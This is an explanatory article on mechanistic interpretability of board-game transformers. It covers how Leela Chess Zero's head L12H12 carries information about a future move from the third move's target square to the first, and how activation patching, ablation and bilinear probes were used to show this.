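# Attention heads that carry information between squares and moves in chess and Othello transformers

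## Tokens, attention and the meaning of time on a board

Board-game transformers are neural networks that take in a game position, or a record of the moves so far, and output a probability for each possible next move. They share their basic architecture with large language models, and researchers study them because what the network computes can be checked against the exact rules of the game. The two most important here are Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine built around a neural network, and Othello-GPT, a small research model that continues records of Othello games. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own.

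An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information from one position in the input to another. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported that one of Leela's networks represents future moves, and that some of its attention heads carry information between the squares of those moves. The finding bears on whether a network chooses its move using many rules of thumb (for example, that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually good) or works out part of the continuation first.

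Here, a move is one turn by one player, so the 2nd move is the opponent's reply. A piece starts on its source square and lands on its target square. The principal variation is the best line of play for both sides from a given position. In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The target square of the 1st move is g6, and that of the 3rd is h4. Without the 3rd move, the 1st would just lose a knight.

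### Inside a transformer layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The network processes a sequence of tokens and keeps a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, at each position. In each layer, attention moves information between positions. A feed-forward network, also called an MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same weights at every position.

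Both parts add their output to the vector they work on instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless some component cancels it, so a token position can store an intermediate result. The paper's account leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Leela applies this step to the residual stream itself, so the running sum also changes scale as it passes through the network.

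Several attention heads work side by side in each layer. From the residual stream at every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a short vector. Stacked into matrices Q, K and V, these give the head's result:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The product QKᵀ is a table of match scores, one for each pairing of a query with a key. Vaswani and colleagues divide the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a range where training barely progresses. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V then gives each position a weighted average of the values, and the head multiplies that average by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

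The table of weights is called the head's attention pattern, and each weight in it is an attention entry. Each row belongs to one query position and describes which tokens that position reads from, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it for language models. So when square A attends to square B, information moves from B to A. The usual wording, "A attends to B", suggests the opposite direction, which causes a good deal of confusion in discussions of chess networks.

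A small invented example makes the direction concrete. Take three squares A, B and C and a head with d = 4. Suppose A's query has dot products of 0, 4 and 0 with the keys of A, B and C. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives 0, 2 and 0. The exponentials of these are 1, 7.39 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107. Let the values be single numbers: 1 at A, 10 at B and 0 at C. The head then writes

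0.107 × 1 + 0.787 × 10 + 0.107 × 0 ≈ 7.98

to A. If B's value drops from 10 to 0, the result at A falls to about 0.11, so A's new content depends almost entirely on B. What B receives depends on a different row. If B's query matches all three keys equally, its weights are one third each and the head writes 3.67 to B. The entry for A reading B (0.787) and the entry for B reading A (0.333) are separate numbers, and a head can have a strong flow one way with hardly any the other way.

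Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head reads from is separable from what it reads there. A large attention entry therefore shows that much of B's value reaches A, but not what that value encodes.

### Two ways of feeding in a game

Leela receives the current board as 64 tokens, one per square. Each token encodes which piece, if any, stands on its square, along with some facts about the whole position, such as castling rights. The input always shows the board from the perspective of the player to move. Attention runs in both directions, so g6 and h4 can read from each other within one layer. Because each token position represents a square, the vector for h4 exists whether or not a piece stands there, and the network can use it to store information about a rook that might land on h4 two moves later.

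Othello-GPT receives a list of moves but never the board, so it has to compute which tiles hold which colour from the moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it on game records written in a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each tile on which a player can place a disc (the four centre tiles start occupied). The model has 8 layers with 8 heads each and a 512-number vector at every position. It was trained to predict legal continuations, with no reward for good play. The version trained on 20 million random games ranked an illegal move first only 0.01% of the time.

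Each token position in Othello-GPT corresponds to a turn. The tenth position holds the tenth move, wherever on the board that disc went. Each position can read only from itself and earlier positions, because a causal mask sets the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Future moves have no token positions yet, so anything the model computes about them must be held at the positions of past moves.

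Chess transformers can use tokens other than squares. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) lists several alternatives. Allie, a model of human play, takes in the sequence of moves. Maia-2, another such model, makes its tokens from the output channels of a convolutional network. A searchless chess network from 2024 uses 77 tokens, which cover the squares and the other contents of a standard text notation. Monroe and colleagues argue for square tokens partly because a researcher can assign each attention weight to a pair of squares. They are defending their own design, and they call their interpretability results preliminary, but this particular advantage is clear. In a network that takes in moves, each attention weight links two turns, so a researcher has to work out what the network has encoded at each turn to learn anything about squares from it.

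### The Leela network T82

Most of the chess experiments use a version of Leela called T82, which has 109 million parameters, 15 layers with 24 heads each, and a residual stream of 768 numbers per square. Each of the 360 heads produces a 64-by-64 attention pattern, which gives roughly 1.5 million attention entries for a single board. The feed-forward parts have 1,024 hidden units, where a typical transformer of this width would have 3,072, so attention makes up an unusually large share of the network. Leela also adds a learned correction, called smolgen, to the match scores before the softmax.

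In competition, Leela pairs its network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and runs the network on the positions it reaches. Jenner and colleagues removed the search. Their network receives one board, makes one forward pass through the 15 layers and outputs a distribution over moves, so any looking ahead has to happen within that pass. The network still plays well without search. A bot using only the policy output of a slightly smaller Leela network reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2600 on Lichess, below the best humans but far above most amateurs. This may be partly because T82 was trained on the search results of an earlier model, so it had to approximate in a single pass what a search would have found.

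The original T82 also takes earlier board positions as input. Jenner and colleagues needed to alter boards slightly in their experiments, and inventing a consistent history for each altered board would have been much harder, so they fine-tuned the network to work without history. The fine-tuned version was as strong as the original, both on their puzzles and in direct play.

To score moves, two small feed-forward networks after the last layer turn each square's final vector into a "source" vector and a "target" vector. The dot product of d4's source vector with h4's target vector is the raw score, or logit, for moving a piece from d4 to h4. Computing this for every pair of squares gives a 64-by-64 table. The network then removes illegal moves and applies a softmax to get probabilities. Pawn promotions need additional computation.

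The logit of a move thus depends on the final vectors of just two squares. In the puzzle, the knight move to g6 is good because of a checkmate on h4, but the final vector at h4 does not directly affect that move's logit. Information at h4 can raise the logit only if attention carries it, in one or more steps, to g6 or the knight's source square by the end of the last layer. This architectural constraint is the reason to look for heads that link the squares of different moves.

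T82 was the strongest network that the Leela project officially supported when Jenner and colleagues began their work, but they mention two stronger successors. Monroe and colleagues describe a Leela network with 191 million parameters that also uses square tokens.

### Three meanings of "time"

Work on these networks uses words such as "earlier", "later" and "backward" for three different orders.

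| Order | Leela T82 | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in an imagined line | Squares of earlier and later moves can exchange information both ways | Future moves have no token positions |
| Moves already played | Absent from the input after fine-tuning | The order of the token positions; information passes only from earlier moves to later ones |
| Layers | 15 steps of computation | 8 steps of computation |

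The model runs its layers one after another, but within a layer, each head computes its results for all positions at once. A head in layer 12 reads the vectors that the first 11 layers have built up, and only later steps of the forward pass can use what it writes.

Jenner and colleagues write that L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12) moves information "backward in time", meaning backward through the imagined line of moves. In the puzzle, information flows from h4, where the 3rd move would land, to g6, where the 1st move lands. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses the phrase in the same sense. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses a more exact phrase, "backward along the principal variation", which specifies the order of moves. The same sentence correctly describes the heads as attending from the first move's target square to the third's, with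 information moving the opposite way.

Backward flow is information passing from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier move in the same line, and forward flow is the reverse. A person calculating a combination needs something like both, to work out what the rook could do once it stood on h4 and then what that implies for the knight move now. In Othello-GPT, "backward" and "forward" refer instead to the order of moves already played. A head that attends to an earlier turn brings information forward from that move to the current position, and the causal mask prevents information from passing from later turns to earlier ones.

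### Patching, ablation and probing

An attention pattern records how strongly one position reads from another on a given input, but the network's output might be the same without that reading. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes visualising attention from removing a head to see what changes.

Activation patching is the more controlled way to intervene. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the experimenter chooses two similar inputs that lead to different outputs, runs the network on one and saves its activations, then runs it on the other while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one. In the Leela experiments, the inputs are a "clean" puzzle and a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as an extra pawn. Jenner and colleagues copy activations from the corrupted run into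 the clean one. If the network then loses confidence in the right move, the overwritten activation held information that the network needed. Copying in the other direction tests whether an activation is enough to restore the right answer, and the two tests can disagree. Where either of two heads could do a job alone, corrupting one may have little effect; Heimersheim and Nanda cite "backup heads" in language models that partly take over when another head fails. Patching also detects only what differs between the two inputs, so the results depend on how the experimenter constructs the pair, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses.

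Zero-ablation needs only one input. The experimenter sets an activation to zero and observes the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching, since zero has no special meaning for most activations and can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. This objection is weaker for an attention entry, because a weight of zero means that one position reads nothing from another. In the invented example above, setting the entry of 0.787 to zero cuts the result at A from 7.98 to 0.11. The other weights are unchanged and no longer add up to one, which is still a small, local departure from normal operation.

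A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. Li and colleagues used probes to read the colour of each tile from Othello-GPT. In the model trained on random games, linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of tiles, while probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7%. The same kind of one-hidden-layer probe was wrong on about 26% when applied to an untrained network. This comparison matters because a flexible probe can learn some of the task itself. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from that. Li and colleagues also altered the activations and checked that the predicted moves changed to match.

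The chess studies measure most interventions by the log-odds reduction for the correct move. If the network gives that move probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A reduction of 1.5 divides the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5. For a move at 50%, the odds fall from 1 to about 0.22, which is a probability of 18%. The change in probability depends on where the move starts. The same reduction takes a move from 90% to 67%, but from 99% only to 96%, and the network would still play the move in both cases.

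## Finding the squares that hold information about future moves

Jenner and colleagues guessed that if Leela works out part of a continuation, it stores information about the 3rd move in its activations at the squares that move involves. Leela scores a move using only the final vectors at the move's source and target squares, and they supposed that earlier layers treat future moves in a similar way. They tested the squares first, then the attention heads.

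### The puzzles

The test needs positions in which looking ahead would help. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, which generates them automatically from games between people. In each puzzle, only one move keeps the advantage. They used only puzzles whose principal variation, included in the data, is at least three moves long.

Many such puzzles are easy to solve by rules of thumb. To remove those, the researchers used a weak network called Little Demon 2, a small version of Leela with 390,000 parameters (T82 has about 280 times as many). They discarded every puzzle in which the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves in the principal variation. This applies to both the 1st and 3rd moves, so in the running example the weak network has to give at most 10% to the knight move to g6 and at most 10% to the checkmate on h4.

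Leela, in contrast, had to give each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%. The researchers know which future move to look for inside Leela when it solves a puzzle, but if it fails, it may have represented any one of many wrong continuations, or none.

The last condition was that the weak network had to give the opponent's reply, the 2nd move, a probability of at least 50%, which means that the reply is easy to find. Jenner explained in a podcast interview, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), that if the opponent had two good replies, the solver's 3rd move would depend on which one the opponent played, so the researchers would not have one specific 3rd move to search for.

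These conditions left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. Most of the others were excluded because the weak network could solve them. Lichess rates its puzzles by how well people do on them, but Jenner and colleagues preferred a measure of difficulty for neural networks.

Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and report that they did not tune them on the results of their experiments. However, Jenner recalls in a post about the work that early experiments on ordinary tactics puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, and that discarding the puzzles a weak network could solve made the results cleaner at once. The researchers thus settled on positions in which the effects were easier to see. That is a reasonable way to find a mechanism, but the size of the effects in these positions is a poor guide to their size in chess generally.

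### The altered positions

Activation patching compares two boards, and the result depends on how they differ. When the researchers patched in activations from another puzzle chosen at random, many parts of the network seemed important, so they learned little. Small changes to the board, made by hand, worked much better as long as they changed the best move for a non-obvious reason. The researchers used the weak network to automate the search for such changes.

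For each puzzle, their program generates a few hundred candidates. It adds a pawn to an empty square, removes a pawn, or moves some other piece to an empty square, making one change per candidate. After discarding illegal positions, Jenner and colleagues keep a candidate only if it meets three conditions:

1. Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
2. The weak network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2. A move at 8%, for example, may drop to about 6.6%.
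3. Leela's evaluation of the position, measured as the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, rises by no more than 0.1.

The second condition removes changes that obviously spoil the move, such as adding an enemy pawn that attacks its target square. The third removes positions in which the old move is worse only because a much better one has appeared, such as capturing a queen. From the remaining candidates, the program picks the one that least changes the weak network's move probabilities.

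In the running example, the altered board differs from the original on h6, which lies between h4 and the black king on h8. A piece on h6 blocks the rook's check, so moving the knight to g6 just loses the knight. If the network evaluated the knight move using only the squares around g6, its output would probably change little.

### Patching one square at a time

Each intervention copies the vector for one square, after one layer, from the altered run into the original run. With 64 squares and 15 layers, there are 960 interventions for each puzzle.

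In the early layers of the running example, patching h6 necessarily has the largest effect, because the two inputs differ only at that square. In the late layers, patching g6, the target square of the first move, has the largest effect. This is expected, because the network computes the knight move's score partly from the vector at g6.

In the middle layers, h4 becomes important, although the two boards are identical at h4 and the network does not use that square's final vector to score the knight move. The feed-forward parts work on each square separately, so any difference between the two runs at h4 must have arrived through attention, either directly from h6 or through other squares. Copying h4's vector from the altered run into the original run lowers the network's probability for a knight move to a different square. This is what we would expect if h4 held something like "the rook gives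 mate here" in the original run, although patching alone cannot establish the content so exactly.

Jenner and colleagues find the same order when they average over the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the target square of the 3rd move reduces the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average (±0.04, two standard errors). A reduction of that size would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 13%.

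For comparison, they took the 61 squares other than the altered square and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, found the largest effect among them in each puzzle, and averaged these maxima. In layer 10 the average is 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to about 37%. This comparison favours the other squares because the maximum can come from a different square in each puzzle. It could come from b7 in one puzzle and e2 in the next, even if neither square matters in the other puzzle. The principal variation fixes the 3rd move's target square in advance, yet the average effect of that square is still more than three times as large.

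The effects vary considerably around these averages. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show no effect, even after the filtering. He and his colleagues examined some of these by hand and could often explain why, but he conceded that their explanations might not convince a reader. When an intervention does work, he said, the probability of the best move often falls from 50% or 60% to around 10%.

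The researchers patched from the altered run into the original, which tests whether a component was necessary, as the blog post *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024) points out. The figure of 1.88 therefore does not show that restoring h4 alone in a run on the altered board would bring the knight move back.

### From the third move's square to the first

The target square of the 3rd move matters most around layers 10 and 11, while the target square of the 1st move dominates after layer 12. The architecture requires information about the 3rd move to pass between these squares if it is to affect the choice of the 1st. Jenner and colleagues used this timing to narrow their search for the attention heads responsible, and one head in layer 12, L12H12, seems to move some of this information.

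Source squares seem to matter less than target squares for both the 1st and the 3rd move. The researchers do not know why. The output layers use both squares of a move, so the architecture alone does not explain the difference.

The squares of the 2nd move show no comparable effect, which is odd if the network follows the line move by move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that there may be little to work out, because the opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles. They also suggest that removing the best reply may not make the 1st move look worse. If the network lost the information that Black can capture on g6, for example, the knight move would hardly become less attractive. The experiment would miss this loss because it measures only how much the network's preference for the 1st move drops.

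The effect may also be missing because patching cannot detect what the two runs have in common. In the running example, Black's reply is the same on both boards, so even if the network stored "pawn takes g6" on some square, copying that square's vector from one run to the other might change very little. The missing effect is therefore weak evidence that the network skips the opponent's move.

### The published version

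Jenner and colleagues posted a preprint on 2 June 2024 and published the paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. Both versions give the figures above: 22,500 puzzles, 1.88 for the target square of the 3rd move and 0.55 for the comparison. They report the same experiment on the same network, so their agreement is not a replication.

Besides move probabilities, Leela outputs probabilities of winning, drawing and losing. In the published version, Jenner and colleagues also repeated the experiments using the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the correct move, and the results were similar overall. They had expected this because both outputs depend on the same 15 layers. Still, the part of Leela that estimates the winning chances takes input from all 64 squares, so the importance of the 3rd move's square does not depend on how Leela scores moves.

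The description of the findings also became more confident, from "an existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the preprint to "clear evidence" in the published abstract. The patching results did not change between the two versions, and they support the earlier phrase at least as well.

### Too many sacrifices

The filter unintentionally changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the 1st and 2nd moves have the same target square, compared with 47% in the original data. When the target square is the same, the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as Black does on g6. Many of these moves are sacrifices, which a player who sees only the next capture would reject. The researchers suggest that sacrifices are especially hard for the weak network.

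This matters because the effects in the study are generally weaker when the two target squares differ. Those puzzles make up only 17% of the set, or roughly 3,800, so the overall averages mostly describe sacrifices and other moves that invite a capture. Jenner and colleagues ran their experiments separately on each group. For the patching of squares, the pattern was qualitatively similar in both, with smaller effects where the targets differ. (L12H12 is the one component whose results differ in kind.)

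When the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square, an effect there could belong to either move, but the group with different targets separates them. In that group, the 2nd move's target square counts among the "other squares", and the effect at the 1st move's target square is still much larger than the maximum over those squares. The late peak therefore belongs to the 1st move, and the overlap does not explain why the 2nd move's squares seem unimportant.

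It is less clear why sacrifices produce larger effects. The researchers suggest that Leela may have components specialised for them, or that sacrifices are simply more "interesting" for the network. A sacrifice also depends unusually heavily on its continuation, since without the 3rd move the player has only lost a piece. A good quiet move often has several advantages, so the network could still prefer it after losing information about one of them. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, which extends the analysis to later moves, also found that the behaviour depends heavily on the position.

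### What solved, forcing puzzles can show

Leela solves every puzzle in the set, so the experiment cannot show how often the network represents a future move and still plays the wrong one, or whether its failures come from following a bad line. Each puzzle also has a forced reply and only one correct continuation, so the results cannot show whether the network compares several lines, which Jenner and colleagues would call search as opposed to look-ahead.

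They also don't show how much look-ahead contributes to ordinary play. In the comments on the post about the work of Jenner and colleagues, Jenner wrote that, anecdotally, the mechanisms were much rarer in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal positions. The filtered set isolates whatever allows Leela to outperform a much weaker network on tactical puzzles, and rules of thumb may still account for most of its play in other positions.

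The filters are less of a problem for the central comparison between squares, because none of them refers to the target square of the 3rd move or requires patching there to have an effect. They do favour altered boards on which the continuation fails for a subtle reason, so it is unsurprising that some information about the continuation matters. But the network could have spread that information over many squares, or moved it straight from h6 to g6.

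A commenter on the same post objected that the network might only have learned a pattern that spans several moves. The example was again the knight move to g6. A network could learn from many games that this move tends to work when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file, unless Black has a knight guarding h4 or a bishop that can drop back to h6. This pattern also depends on information about h4, so patching that square would do the same damage whether or not the network had worked through the moves.

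Jenner replied that he saw no sharp boundary between the two. A learned rule might cover only a rook mating on h4, rook mates anywhere on the h-file, or all rook mates, and each step makes it more like a general procedure. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle. The patching results are compatible with most of this range, because they show where the information is but not how the network computed it. They are evidence against a rule that looks only at the surroundings of the 1st move, since such a rule would not need information from h4. Jenner relied mainly on the attention heads to support the claim that Leela uses shared mechanisms across many kinds of position.

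## Head L12H12 and the path from the third move to the first

Jenner and colleagues did not know beforehand whether any single one of Leela's 360 heads carried information about the rook's mate on h4 towards g6. They searched with activation patching, as they had for the squares, and then tried to work out what the head they found was doing. Vasil Georgiev, a co-author, first noticed the head and guessed that it connected the target squares of the 3rd and 1st moves.

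### Patching one head at a time

Each intervention replaces one head's output on the original board with the same head's output on the altered board. A head in T82 produces 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and the researchers swap all of them together. There are 360 interventions per puzzle, one for each head.

Averaged over the puzzles, L12H12 has a much larger effect on the log odds of the correct move than any other head. Jenner and colleagues show these averages only as a colour map. When they measure the log odds of winning instead, they report an effect of 0.49 for L12H12, and they describe the head as just as important for this output as for the choice of move. A reduction of 0.49 in the log odds would take a probability from 50% to about 38%.

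This is small compared with the average of 1.88 for patching the 3rd move's target square in layer 10. Patching h4 changes what every later head reads from that square, while patching L12H12 changes only one head. Still, the gap suggests that L12H12 carries only part of the information that leaves h4, or that other heads make up for some of the loss. The researchers think other heads may also move information backward. Another head, L14H3, has a larger effect on the winning chances than L12H12 does.

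L12H12 is almost certainly the thirteenth head of the thirteenth layer. Jenner and colleagues describe it as the 12th head in the 12th layer, but the axes of their plots start at zero. Leela's own files also seem to count from zero. *Visualise Heatmaps*, a notebook for the lczerolens library for inspecting Leela networks, lists a transformer's layers from "encoder0" upwards. The head reads vectors produced by twelve earlier layers, and two more layers follow it.

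Patching a whole head does not show which squares are involved. L12H12 could matter because of what it writes to g6, to the knight's source square or to any other square. Its output could also differ between the two boards because it reads from a different square on the altered board, or because it reads from the same square and that square holds different information. To narrow this down, the researchers looked at the head's attention pattern.

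### The entry that links the two target squares

In L12H12, the entry with the 1st move's target square as the query and the 3rd move's target square as the key is often large. In the running example, this entry determines how much g6 attends to h4. Jenner and colleagues first noticed this informally, then counted how often it happens. The entry is the largest of the 4,096 in the head's pattern in 29.8% of the puzzles (about 6,700). If the largest entry fell on a random pair of squares, it would be this one in only five or six puzzles.

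Random placement is an easy standard to beat, because attention in a trained network tends to fall on squares where something is happening, and the 1st and 3rd moves both land on such squares. But the count does show, as patching could not, that the same head links different pairs of squares in different puzzles, such as g6 to h4 in one position. These pairs have in common the roles of their squares in the continuation. This is the kind of evidence behind Jenner's claim of shared mechanisms.

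The size of the entry also implies that the vectors entering layer 12 already distinguish h4 from the other squares that g6 could read from, because the network computes the match score between g6 and h4 from those vectors. L12H12 therefore seems to pass on a continuation that earlier layers have at least partly identified.

However, the count does not show that any of this reading affects the chosen move.

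### Zeroing a single entry

To test whether this information matters, Jenner and colleagues set this one entry to zero. In the running example, g6 then receives nothing from h4 through L12H12, but it still receives information from the other 63 squares. They left the other 359 heads unedited, though the change can affect attention weights in later layers. The experiment needs no altered board, so its result does not depend on a choice of alterations.

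In more than 10% of the puzzles, zeroing the entry lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing all 4,095 other entries of L12H12 at once and keeping only this one had a much smaller effect. So for the puzzles as a whole, most of L12H12's contribution to the choice of move passes through the link between the two target squares, a result that neither head patching nor the attention pattern could have shown.

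Jenner and colleagues stress that the intervention changes only one of about 1.5 million attention entries, which makes the result sound somewhat more surprising than it is. The 64 weights in each row add up to one, so the average entry is about 0.016 and most entries can carry very little. The entry for g6 reading h4 is often the largest in its head, so zeroing it removes far more than zeroing a typical entry would. The comparison with the head's other 4,095 entries is more informative because it includes all the other large ones. Jenner also told Filan that completely zeroing a random other head has a very small effect.

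The published paper does not specify whether the researchers rescaled the remaining weights in the row to add up to one. Rescaling can change the result. In the invented example with squares A, B and C, zeroing the entry of 0.787 left A with about 0.11. If we also rescaled the other two weights, each would rise from 0.107 to 0.5, and A would receive 0.5. The intervention would then remove one reading and also strengthen all the others.

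Jenner and colleagues appear not to have rescaled the remaining attention weights. They write of zeroing "just one floating-point number", whereas rescaling would change the whole row. They also compare this with zeroing the 4,095 other entries, which leaves 63 of the 64 rows with no weight at all, and a row of zeros cannot be rescaled. If they treated both interventions alike, the effect of zeroing the single entry comes only from removing what g6 would have read from h4.

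#### Could the damage come from zeroing itself?

The small experiment in *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* illustrates the general risk of zero-ablation. It looked for the attention head behind one feature in the language model Gemma-2-2B. Setting one head's output to zero reduced the feature by 57%, which made that head look like the source. Replacing the output with its average instead raised the feature by 7%. The feature apparently depended on a contribution that the head makes on almost any input, and hardly at all on the head's response to the particular text. The test covers one layer of one model, and the author warns against relying on the exact sizes of these effects.

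An equivalent check in Leela would set the entry for g6 reading h4 to its average over many positions, or to its value on the altered board. Jenner and colleagues report neither, but two of their results make it unlikely that zeroing alone explains the damage. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries is a cruder disturbance, yet it usually does less harm than zeroing this one. And the search that first singled out L12H12 inserted outputs that the network had produced on another board, rather than zeros.

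#### The typical puzzle

The figure of more than 1.5 describes the upper tail of the distribution. Jenner and colleagues plot the puzzles sorted by effect size, and the median effect is much smaller, though they do not quote it in the text. Sampling error is tiny with 22,500 puzzles, but the researchers note that unknown systematic errors could be much larger than their error bars.

The effect may be weak in a given puzzle for several reasons. The information may reach g6 through other heads or through a third square. Other computations in the network may favor the right move, or the network may not use the 3rd move in that position at all. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases. The paper also does not report whether the puzzles with large effects are mostly those where the entry is the largest in the head, as one would expect if the head's influence depended on how strongly g6 reads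 from h4.

The researchers conclude that this pathway is crucial "in a substantial fraction of states". That wording fits the evidence, but calling L12H12 the mechanism by which Leela looks ahead would be too strong, even for this carefully selected set of puzzles.

### What the head could be reading

The ablation shows that the network uses information from h4 at g6, but it doesn't identify that information. The vector at h4 might encode that a rook will land there and give mate, or only that the rook on d4 can reach the square, or that no black piece guards it. Each of these would help the network evaluate the knight move, and zeroing the entry removes all of them at once.

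Patching in h4's vector from the altered run does great damage in layer 10, so at least some of the important content at h4 changes when the mate no longer works. One could test whether L12H12 reads this content by keeping its attention pattern fixed and replacing only the value it reads from h4 with the value from the altered board, but the paper doesn't include this experiment. Jenner and colleagues instead used a probe to check whether the 3rd move can be decoded from the vectors.

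### A probe modelled on the head

The design of the probe follows from how L12H12 chooses where to read. Write h(x) for the vector at square x after layer 11, t₁ and t₃ for the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, and W_Q and W_K for the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. The match score for t₁ reading t₃ is, apart from scaling,

h(t₁)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K h(t₃)

This expression is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is fixed. (The paper prints the two squares in the opposite order, which would make t₃ the query. This looks like a slip, since its text and plots use t₁ as the query.) The score is often high when t₃ is the right square, so it could be used to predict the 3rd move. But L12H12 was trained to help choose a move, not to identify the 3rd move as accurately as possible, so the researchers kept the form of the expression and trained new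 matrices to predict the 3rd move.

The probe works in two steps. It first predicts the target square of the 3rd move:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c]

h now stands for the vectors after whichever layer the researchers are testing. U and V are learned matrices that each reduce a vector from 768 numbers to 32, the same size as the head's queries and keys. c is a learned constant, though as written it is the same for all 64 squares and cancels out in the softmax. In the running example, t₁ is g6, which the researchers can take from Leela's output because Leela solves the puzzle. The probe compares g6's vector with the vector at each of the 64 squares and turns the scores into probabilities. The probe is correct if h4 gets the highest probability.

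The second step predicts the source square of the 3rd move, s₃, with separate matrices U′ and V′ and another constant:

Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax over y of [h(y)ᵀ U′ᵀ V′ h(t₃) + c′]

Given h4, this step should pick out d4, where the rook stands. Jenner and colleagues train it on the true target squares, but in use it relies on the target the first step predicts, so an error in the first step carries over to the second.

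The probe's bilinear form lets it test whether a square is the right follow-up to a particular first move. A probe that examined each square alone could learn only whether the square's vector looks like that of some future target. The researchers trained one bilinear probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and evaluated it on the remaining 30%. Other training settings, and sizes other than 32, gave about the same results.

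#### Results and the baseline

Accuracy for the target square of the 3rd move mostly rises through the network and peaks at 92% (±1) after layer 12. The abstract describes this result more loosely as predicting the move, and the paper gives no separate accuracy for the source square.

The same probe reaches only 15% (±2) on a copy of Leela with random weights. Guessing uniformly among 64 squares would give 1.6%, so the probe beats chance even on the random network. That network still receives the positions of all the pieces, and Leela's input also encodes, for each square, which other squares some type of piece could reach from it in one move. The puzzles may also have regularities, such as 3rd moves that tend to land near the enemy king. The gap between 15% and 92% shows that the probe depends on what Leela has learned and could not have solved the puzzles by itself from a scrambled copy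 of the board.

The probe's 92% and the head's 29.8% cannot be compared directly. The probe chooses among 64 squares, with the 1st move's target already given. The head's entry has to be the largest in the whole table, including the 63 rows for other squares. A fair comparison with the probe would use how often h4 gets the largest weight in g6's row. That must happen in at least 29.8% of puzzles, but the paper does not report the figure.

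The peak after layer 12 is also hard to interpret. L12H12 takes its input from layer 11, and by the end of layer 12 it has written information from h4 into g6, which may make it easier for a probe to match the two squares. The accuracy after layer 11 would better indicate what information is available when the head computes its attention pattern, though it still leaves out the smolgen correction. Jenner and colleagues say only that the query-key part of the pattern is enough to identify the 3rd move's target.

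#### From readable to used

The probe's accuracy does not establish that L12H12 uses the same information. The head has its own matrices, and the probe's matrices could pick up a different representation of the same move, one that no later layer uses. Jenner told Filan that with the probe alone he would have been "pretty worried about any actual mechanistic claims", because the probe's results are clearly about future moves but only correlational. He said the interventions provide causal evidence, which has to be interpreted before it counts as evidence of look-ahead.

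The claim that L12H12 transports the 3rd move itself rests on combining two separate results: a probe can identify the move from the activations, and the output depends on the route between its target square and that of the 1st move. A natural way to connect these results would be to edit the activations along the direction that the probe found. Jenner and his colleagues tried subtracting this direction, and the network often played worse, but random changes did about as much damage, so the effect was not specific to the 3rd move. Jenner said it would be better to add a vector from the probe and make the network choose a different, predictable move, but they had no such result. Li and colleagues' edits to Othello-GPT did have predictable effects of this kind.

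### When the first two moves land on different squares

The first two moves share a target square in 83% of puzzles. In those puzzles, the same entry carries information from the 3rd move's target to the targets of both the 1st and 2nd moves, so the ablation cannot distinguish a path to the 1st move from a path to the 2nd.

In the other 17% of puzzles, Jenner and colleagues found instead that zeroing the 4,095 other entries does more damage than zeroing the link between the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. Zeroing those entries also does more damage in this group than over the full set of puzzles, while every other ablation has a smaller effect here. The researchers suggest that the head may perform a different function in such positions, and that this function seems less important because patching the head's whole output has a much weaker effect in this group. The comparison is also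 between 4,095 weights and one, although the single entry still had the larger effect over the full set.

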